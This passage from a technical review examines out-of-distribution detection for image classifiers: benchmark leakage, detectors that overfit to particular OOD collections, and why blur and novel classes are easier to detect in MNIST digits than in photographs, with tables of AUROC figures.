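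The irrelevant directions discussed earlier are thus a large practical problem, but removing them this way requires having the OOD images in advance. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove them using only normal images, but it gave little or no improvement for the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues find problems with several other remedies. One is to measure the uncertainty in a network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but a larger training set does not make unfamiliar images less common. In their experiment, detection got worse with more normal data.

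Another remedy is to add a class for everything else. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

#### The case for using them anyway

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) makes a practical case for post-hoc detectors. They work with an existing classifier, leave its accuracy unchanged and need no examples of images that nobody can predict. A detector can rely on an indirect sign if that sign usually appears when something is wrong, and an AUROC of 0.957 for far-OOD images on ImageNet is much better than no warning.

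Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A network trained to separate hundreds of animals is more likely to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat than one trained on cats, airplanes and trucks.

Their argument shows that training a classifier gives no assurance that a detector built on it will work. The detector may still work in a particular application, and developers can test this with the kinds of image they expect. The argument is strongest for classes that closely resemble the known ones and weakest for far-OOD images and networks with broad training.

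### Errors in the benchmark images

Some OOD collections contain images of known classes. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images from their CIFAR-10 test because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and 2,502 from the CIFAR-100 test. Tiny ImageNet's test set has 10,000 images, so without this removal, a quarter of the images labeled OOD in the CIFAR-100 test would belong to known classes.

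If a detector ranked the truly new images perfectly and treated the familiar ones like any other normal image, its AUROC would be only

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

Labelling errors left in the test set therefore lower a good detector's score, more so on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, where the same calculation gives 0.94. These errors could explain part of an apparent difference between datasets.

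Other errors make detection look too easy. Earlier researchers often used resized copies of Tiny ImageNet and of a collection of scenes. These copies contain visible processing artefacts, so a detector can identify them without using their content. The first version of OpenOOD also let researchers train methods on outliers from classes that appeared in the test. Zhang and colleagues replaced these outliers with images from 597 other classes.

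Even that replacement may not be different enough from the test data, because its 597 classes and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, Outlier Exposure on a CIFAR-100 network detected Tiny ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.999 but CIFAR-10 with only 0.767. The method's published near-OOD score, 0.883, is the average of the two, so it doesn't show the gap between them.

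Large-scale pretraining is another source of leakage. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Among the 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others with nearly the same accuracy. Their training data had already included the "new" classes. The same problem is hard to rule out for models trained on a large part of the internet.

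### Detectors that recognise a collection

A detector can also learn to recognise the collection that its OOD examples came from. Testing on held-out images from the same collection doesn't reveal this, because they share its peculiarities. Lee and Kang measured the effect by holding out whole collections.

They fitted each detector twice. In one version, the fitting data included half the images of an OOD collection, and the test used the other half. In the other version, the OOD images in the fitting data came only from other collections. Both versions used the same test images and the same normal fitting images.

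| Detector | ImageNet, familiar collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, familiar collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted to OOD images | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One setting chosen on a separate validation collection | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear fit to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

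On CIFAR-100, the linear fit to all features appears to be by far the best detector in the usual test, but it is the worst on a new OOD collection. On ImageNet, it also loses most of its apparent gain on a new collection but remains slightly ahead. A detector can therefore learn something general from OOD examples, though much less than the usual test suggests.

The formula for separation explains the loss. Let Δ be the average difference between the features of an OOD collection and those of normal images, after rescaling by normal variation. A linear detector fitted to that collection looks along Δ and reaches a separation equal to its length, ‖Δ‖. A detector fitted to other collections looks along their average direction, at an angle θ to Δ, and reaches only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is

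d′(familiar) − d′(new) = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If ‖Δ‖ is 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. Across 274 combinations of ImageNet network and detector input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

The angle depends largely on whether the detector's inputs identify which class an image resembles. One OOD collection might lie near the bird classes and another near the furniture classes, and a detector with access to all features can learn those associations. Lee and Kang tested this by sorting the list of an image's distances to all classes, which keeps every distance but hides which class it belongs to. With 13 inputs, the loss on a new ImageNet collection was 0.115 for the unsorted list and 0.023 for the sorted one.

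This result complicates the interpretation of the oracle experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained and tested each oracle on the same OOD collection. Part of each oracle's success may have come from recognising that collection. If so, the gap between an ordinary detector and the oracle could overstate the benefit of detecting unfamiliar content better.

Detectors that use only normal images, including the basic Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods, avoid the problem because they have no OOD collection to memorise. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation collection, as OpenOOD recommends, also caused no measurable loss.

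### Better classifiers, worse detectors?

Krumpl and colleagues tested an assumption many researchers have made, that a more accurate classifier makes a better detector. They used 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD collections and averaged the results for each network.

Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.19%, the standard network's accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that point, the correlation was −0.082, which is so weak that it suggests the benefit stops more than it suggests that higher accuracy harms detection. Most of the networks below 76.19% had been trained to resist adversarial images, so the positive correlation there partly reflects that one kind of training.

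The decline was clear for some detectors, including ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, but almost absent for Gram matrices. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but make the features more compact and the largest logits more similar, so normal and OOD images are harder to tell apart.

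Whether a data augmentation method improves out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can depend on the detector. Zhang and colleagues found that a variant of MixUp raised accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 87.3%. It also raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 for softmax confidence, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.794 for ASH.

Comparisons between digits and photographs have the same problem. Researchers often train digit networks with little data augmentation and photograph networks with a lot, so the training method can change along with the dataset. Matching the two networks' accuracy is useful but would not remove this difference.

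### Images from sorting machines and microscopes

Most benchmark images come from the web, where photographers choose what to show. ICONIC-444 is closer to an industrial task, with more than 3.1 million photographs in 444 classes from a prototype sorting machine. The camera, lighting and background vary little, so a detector cannot pick out an unfamiliar object just from differences between photo collections.

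Sorting also requires far fewer false alarms than the usual benchmark threshold allows, since that threshold would reject 5% of good items. If the operator can tolerate rejecting only 0.1% of them, and their scores are Gaussian, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above their mean score.

| AUROC | Separation d′ | Foreign objects caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 22% |
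| 0.98 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 0.9996 | 4.7 | 95% |

An AUROC that would lead most photograph benchmarks could thus miss more than three-quarters of the foreign objects.

Changes in the image add to this. The almond-sorting test described earlier used real photographs but simulated noise. Dust on a lens or a failing lamp would affect many consecutive images in the same way, whereas random noise differs from one image to the next.

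Detection results may also be less consistent for simulated sensor faults than for new objects. When Krumpl and colleagues included artificial images designed to imitate such faults, results varied more between networks and detectors than they did for near-OOD photographs, so success with one classifier is a poor guide to success with another.

Kagiyama and colleagues tested simulated blur on microscope images of cells and found that the usual shortcut of blurring the downsized image was a fair substitute for blurring the original. This is a limited check on simulated blur, because both blurs were Gaussian and uniform across the image, while a real slide can be sharp in one area and out of focus in another.

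Whole pathology slides also vary because laboratories use different stains and scanners, which can change colour, contrast and sharpness all at once. Kahya and colleagues' detector uses only one example slide per class, so each class is represented by a single laboratory. A slide of a known disease from another laboratory could then look unusual because of its stain. To measure that risk, researchers would need slides of the same tissue from several laboratories, and blurring slides from one laboratory would not be a substitute.

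## Why digits and photographs give different results

MNIST digits have simpler pixel values than photographs, vary in fewer ways, come from a narrower source and contain less detail, and their classes are easier to tell apart. Any of these differences could change how well a detector works. Testing detectors on datasets that resemble digits in some respects and photographs in others can help show which differences matter.

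### Blur on nearly black-and-white images

Most pixels in an MNIST image are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). We can compare a row of six pixels that crosses a stroke two pixels wide with a row from a softly lit part of a photograph. A simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
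| Photograph, inner four pixels | 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.50, 0.48 |

The outer pixels of the photograph's row are 0.40 and 0.50. Blurring changes four pixels of the stroke by 0.25, giving them grey values that the sharp row lacked. It changes the photograph's pixels by less than 0.04, and their new values would be ordinary in any photograph. A detector that only counted grey pixels could flag the blurred stroke but not the blurred photograph.

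The size of the change depends on contrast. Where brightness jumps by h between two flat areas, this blur changes the value of the pixel on each side of the edge by h/4. Photographs also have strong edges, such as a black car against snow, and blur alters those as much as it alters a pen stroke. Real MNIST digits also have some grey pixels along their edges. The two rows therefore exaggerate the difference between the datasets.

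Photographs also vary in focus before anyone blurs them. Gaussian blurs combine by adding their variances, so a blur of σ₂ on top of an existing blur of σ₁ gives

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Applying a 1-pixel blur to a perfectly sharp digit raises its total blur from 0 to 1 pixel, but applying it to a photograph that already has 2 pixels of blur raises the total only to 2.24. If normal photographs have between 0 and 2 pixels of blur, a sharp photograph blurred by 1 pixel is still within the normal range.

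Even when blur is obvious in the pixels, a network can remove it before a detector reads the activations. Mu and Gilmer discuss an MNIST classifier that was trained to resist adversarial images and does so by thresholding pixel values at about 0.5. This turns the blurred stroke back into 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the later layers receive the same input as they would from the sharp stroke.

The classifier's accuracy is consistent with this explanation. It classified 93.9% of digits correctly under glass blur and 93.5% under motion blur, almost the same as an ordinary network. A detector that uses this classifier's later layers could miss blur that is plainly visible in the pixels. On brightened digits, the classifier's accuracy was only 44.6%, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network, presumably because brightening raises the background above the threshold.

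### How many ways the images vary

Pope and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of independent directions in which the images of a dataset vary locally. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. In a region with d dimensions, the number of images within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so with many dimensions most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at image x is

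m(x) = [ (1 / (k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours. With k = 3, distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 give a dimension of 2.0, and distances of 1, 1.05 and 1.1 give 14. To combine the images, Pope and colleagues average 1/m(x) and invert the result. They checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs, made by an image generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and got estimates of around ten.

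| Dataset | Whole dataset | Two classes at a time, all images at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 9.8 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 19 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23 | not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet | 43 | 19.8 |

The two columns use different settings, so estimates can only be compared within a column. MNIST varies in the fewest ways in both. ImageNet's estimate is 3.3 times MNIST's in the first column but only twice MNIST's in the second, so part of the difference comes from ImageNet's larger images or more numerous classes.

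The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 fits the theory of spread, but it may be too small to matter much. With a shift of δ = 3, the earlier formula for the Mahalanobis detector gives an AUROC of 0.83 for 13 directions and 0.78 for 26. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a network's features may not have the same dimension as the pixels.

Researchers can also raise the intrinsic dimension deliberately. Pope and colleagues scaled, moved, rotated and sheared characters in various typefaces. Applying all four changes raised the estimated dimension from 3.2 to 9.4. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 raised its estimate from 21 to as much as 197. As the dimension rose in both experiments, classifiers generally needed more training images to reach the same accuracy.

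Pope and colleagues did not test detectors. In the nearest equivalent to such a test, Miller and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits and found adversarial images harder to detect. The noise probably raised the intrinsic dimension, but it also made the normal digits vary by larger amounts, so the experiment can't show which change made detection harder.

Across datasets, intrinsic dimension predicts detection performance poorly. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10, yet most detectors do worse on it. ImageNet has the highest estimate, but the five OpenOOD detectors compared earlier detected far-OOD images better there than on CIFAR-100. Intrinsic dimension measures the number of directions in which images vary, but not how far they vary along each one, and a classifier's features may preserve some directions and lose others.

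### Variation within a class

*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberately crude detector for CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the normal class and everything else as anomalous. It treats a low number of blue pixels as a sign of an anomaly, and its AUROC was 0.68. Twelve more sophisticated detectors, tuned without examples of anomalies, scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on the same task.

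Airplanes in photographs differ in shape, size and direction, so the sky may be their most consistent feature. A detector that relies on the sky will tend to accept a bird in flight and flag an airplane on a runway. It will also miss blur, since a blurred airplane has about as much blue around it as a sharp one. An MNIST digit has a plain black background, so a detector has little to learn from except the stroke.

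The twelve detectors learned from unlabelled images of airplanes and did not use the activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A classifier has to tell airplanes from birds, which also appear against the sky, so its features should depend less on the background. The result is therefore better evidence about how much photographs vary than about how much a classifier's features vary.

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, ran a test using only MNIST, which avoids the differences between digits and photographs. In one version, a single digit is normal and the other nine are anomalous. In the other, the five even digits are normal and the odd ones are anomalous.

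| Detector | One digit normal | Even digits normal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.977 | 0.869 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.975 | 0.885 |
| KDAD | 0.989 | 0.904 |
| RD4AD | 0.989 | 0.887 |

The figures are AUROC. Making the normal images more varied lowered all four by 0.08 to 0.11, while the pixel values, image size and source stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence that variety itself makes detection harder. At least one of the detectors, RD4AD, also works on network activations. A second network learns to reconstruct a fixed network's activations on normal images, and its errors give the anomaly score.

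Part of the drop may come from overlap between odd and even digits rather than from variety. An odd digit now has five normal digits it might resemble instead of one, and a 9 can look very like a 4. The detectors also received the even digits as one unlabelled group. A Mahalanobis detector's performance might drop less because it has a separate mean for each class.

### What the network learns to ignore

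A classifier can also lose information that a detector needs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens when all the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays. The fact that an image is an X-ray doesn't help distinguish one disease from another, so training doesn't push the network to keep that information, but a detector would need it to reject a picture of a cat.

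Their proof divides an image x into features that determine its class, x_y, and features that identify its domain, x_d, and assumes that the two are independent. It treats training as a search for a representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here y is the label, and I(a; b), the mutual information, measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The first term penalises a representation for keeping information about the image, the second rewards it for information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. Keeping x_d would increase the first term without improving the second. The best representation that still determines the label therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0.

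Real training doesn't compress images this completely, as Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for partial losses by training networks on 11 narrow datasets. In each, they held out a third of the classes and tested detectors both on those classes and on images from other domains, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. These are some of the FPR95 figures for a ResNet-50, where lower is better:

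| Training images | Softmax confidence, other domains | Mahalanobis, other domains | Mahalanobis, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.7% | 6.3% | 75.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 76.6% | 3.8% | 91.4% |
| Colon tissue | 53.0% | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Satellite images | 49.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% |
| Food | 63.7% | 52.1% | 76.8% |

Softmax confidence was poor at detecting images that a person would reject at once. For the satellite network, softmax confidence had a higher FPR95 on images from other domains (49.8%) than on unfamiliar kinds of land (41.3%). The Mahalanobis detector usually did much better, so the network's features often still held domain information that the softmax output had lost.

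Yang, Kar and colleagues then added a first check, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses features from the large pretrained model DINOv2. On colon tissue, this cut a nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 for other domains from 13.2% to 0.2%. The improvement fits their argument, but DINOv2 differs from the colon network in size, design and training method as well as in the breadth of its training images.

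Narrow training data may well hurt detection, but it can't explain an advantage for digits. Few datasets are narrower than MNIST, so it should make a digit network especially bad at rejecting images from other domains. In the first version of OpenOOD, however, the five detectors compared earlier reached a far-OOD AUROC of at least 0.967 on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is also narrow and did well with the Mahalanobis detector, while food photographs, which share a domain but vary greatly, did worst of the five datasets in the table.

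#### Would a digit network ignore blur?

Nearly all MNIST digits are sharp, so sharpness seems to be domain information that a network trained on them could discard. The network might then be insensitive to blur, and blur would not show up in its activations.

The proof does not establish this. If sharpness never varies among the training images, its mutual information with any representation is zero, even if blur would change that representation drastically. For example, a unit that detects the edge of a stroke by subtracting one pixel value from the next outputs 1 for the sharp stroke above and 0.5 for the blurred one. Training on sharp digits does not penalize this drop.

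A photograph of a dog has the same label when it is slightly out of focus, so a network trained on photographs of varying sharpness gains accuracy from features that change little with sharpness. Deliberate training on blurred images has a similar effect in at least some networks. Networks trained on photographs may therefore react less to mild blur than networks trained on digits, which would make mild blur harder to detect in photographs.

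The evidence from digits is too thin to settle the matter. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network still labelled about 94% of blurred digits correctly, but they recorded only its labels, not its activations, and the features can change a lot without changing the label. The thresholding classifier also shows that a digit network can become insensitive to blur through training unrelated to blur.

### When new classes look more normal than known ones

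If a new class resembles the normal images closely enough, it can get lower anomaly scores than they do. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by holding out one class at a time as the anomaly and fitting detectors to all the other classes as a single unlabelled group.

To measure overlap, they found the k nearest neighbours of each image and calculated the share with a different label:

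leakage = neighbours with a different label / k

If three of a cat image's ten nearest neighbours belong to other classes, its leakage is 0.3. A dataset's leakage is the average over its images. It would be about 0.9 if the images came from ten equally common classes scattered at random.

The experiments used three standard detectors and two representations: raw pixels and codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and rebuild images. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

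| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% of cases | 7% of cases |
| Fashion-MNIST | codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

On CIFAR-10, holding out a class was almost as likely to give a reversed ranking as a correct one. For example, four normal images might score 1, 4, 7 and 10, because the nine normal classes include both plain and unusual pictures. Four images of the held-out class might score 2, 3, 3 and 5, because they all resemble something common. The held-out image should score higher than the normal one, but it does so in only 5 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.31.

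Ascárate and colleagues reject reversing the score as a fix, because the right direction depends on which class appears. The same problem occurs in tests by Škvára and colleagues, where a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.66 with airplanes as the normal class but 0.42 with cars.

Leakage doesn't fully explain the results, because it was nearly the same for the two representations of Fashion-MNIST, but reversals were far more common with the codes. Three datasets are also too few to separate the effect of overlap from the effects of colour and background.

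Neither representation used class labels, whereas a classifier uses them to learn to separate the known classes. Leakage among those classes should be much lower in its features, but a class it has never seen can still overlap with them. Detectors that use classifier activations can therefore also fail because of overlap, as they did on Li and colleagues' photographs of dogs.

Blurring an image does not change its class, so detecting blur depends instead on how closely the blurred image's features resemble those of normal images that are naturally soft, plain or out of focus. CIFAR-10 probably has many more such images than MNIST, but class leakage does not measure them.

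### Why simple images can look normal

The remaining explanation comes from generative models, which learn how probable each image is. Smooth images are easy to predict, so they can get a high density even if they look nothing like the training set. Suppose a model expects each pixel to equal the one before it, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation s. Then

−log p = constant + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)² / 2s²

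Blurring the four photograph pixels in the first table reduces their sum of squared differences from 0.0150 to 0.0033, which makes them more probable. Real models are much more complex, but they also learn that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike.

This could explain why Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to its own training images. Serrà and colleagues later traced such failures to image complexity and proposed correcting the density for how well each image compresses.

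Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, tested blurred photographs directly. They used a singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel d as a sum of simple patterns:

d = Σ σ_t u_t v_tᵀ

Each pattern is a column of numbers, u_t, multiplied by a row, v_t, and σ_t is the pattern's strength. A channel of 32 by 32 pixels has at most 32 patterns. Choi and Chung dropped the 28 weakest, which removed fine detail. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 scored these images as more normal than the originals.

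Random network distillation, which is not a density model, also gave blurred photographs lower anomaly scores than sharp ones. In this method, one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training images, and its copying error on a new image is the anomaly score. The outputs for blurred photographs were evidently easier to copy, even though the copying network had never trained on blurred photographs.

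To fix this, Choi and Chung also trained the copying network on blurred images, for which it had to copy a different random network. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of house numbers the method caught rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, and the share of scene images from 76.2% to 95.6%. They used OOD examples to choose the amount of blur, which inflates these figures. With ordinary Gaussian blur, the method caught only 47.4% of the house numbers.

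Digits might behave differently. The simple model above would also rate the blurred stroke as more likely, because blurring lowers its squared differences from 2 to 0.625. But a model trained on MNIST can learn that grey pixels are rare, which would lower its rating of the blurred stroke. Blur should therefore look normal more often in photographs than in digits, although the earlier tests of Glow showed that blurred photographs don't always look normal.

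Only part of this applies to classifiers. A classifier's features do not represent the probability of an image, and training can remove details that matter to a density model. But a detector that treats weak activations as normal can make the same mistake as a density model. This happened with blurred photographs when Xu-Darme and colleagues tested a detector based on activation ranges.

### Tests on datasets in between

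The explanations make different predictions for three datasets that share some properties with MNIST. Fashion-MNIST has grey pictures on black backgrounds, the same size as MNIST's. SVHN has the same ten digits as MNIST, but in colour photographs. MNIST-M has the MNIST digits combined with random coloured patches.

| Explanation | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | close to MNIST | like photographs | like photographs |
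| Number of ways of varying | not measured | between MNIST and CIFAR-10 | harder than MNIST if features record the background |
| Discarded domain information | close to MNIST | close to MNIST | close to MNIST |
| Class overlap | harder than MNIST for similar clothes | close to MNIST in a classifier's features | close to MNIST in a classifier's features |
| Image complexity | blur less visible than on MNIST | blur can look normal | blur can look normal |

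#### Clothes

Results on Fashion-MNIST are evidence against pixel values being the main reason new classes are easier to detect in digits than in photographs. When Yang, Kar and colleagues held out a third of the clothing classes, softmax confidence detected them with an AUROC of 0.738. In the first version of OpenOOD, it scored 0.962 for held-out digits and 0.853 for held-out CIFAR-10 classes. The networks and the numbers of classes differed, but new clothing classes were clearly harder to detect than new digits, even though both datasets have black backgrounds.

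Overlap between classes fits these results better. In the main tests by Škvára and colleagues, a variational autoencoder, a common generative model, had an AUROC of 0.99 when trousers were the normal class and 0.91 when coats were. Coats look like pullovers and shirts, while trousers don't look like any other class in the dataset.

#### House numbers

SVHN is the hardest case for anyone who thinks digits are easy because of their shapes. Škvára and colleagues also reported these AUROCs, averaged over ten choices of anomaly class:

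| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GANomaly | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Photographed digits gave the worst detection results, although their intrinsic dimension is lower than CIFAR-10's. A likely reason is that wall colour, lighting and neighbouring digits change the pixels far more than the identity of the central digit does.

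The order isn't fixed, however. When Škvára and colleagues tuned their detectors with examples of anomalies, the best AUROC was 0.74 on SVHN and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. These detectors also learned without class labels. Training a classifier to read house numbers favors features that ignore the wall, so detectors that use those features could do much better.

#### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Cao and colleagues trained RD4AD on plain MNIST, with one digit as the normal class, and then tested it on MNIST-M. Its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.581, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Both the normal and the anomalous digits in MNIST-M had coloured backgrounds, so the detector had to recognise the anomalous digits despite the colours.

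The paper's own method trains the detector to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, and adjusts the features of test images towards those of normal ones. It raised the AUROC on MNIST-M to 0.709 but lowered it slightly on plain digits, to 0.969.

The experiment shows how easily a background absent from training can hide a digit. It doesn't show what happens when coloured backgrounds are normal, because the detector never trained on them. To test the explanations in the table, researchers would have to train both the classifier and the detector on MNIST-M.

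#### Blur

Cao and colleagues also blurred photographs. With one CIFAR-10 class treated as normal, RD4AD's AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.667 under strong defocus blur. On MVTec, a set of industrial photographs in which images of the same product look much alike, it barely changed under moderate blur, from 0.986 to 0.989.

The contrast fits an explanation based on variety, but the blur was stronger on CIFAR-10 (severity level 5) than on MVTec (level 3). In both tests, the normal and anomalous images were equally blurred, so the figures measure how well the detector finds unusual content in blurred images, not whether it detects the blur.
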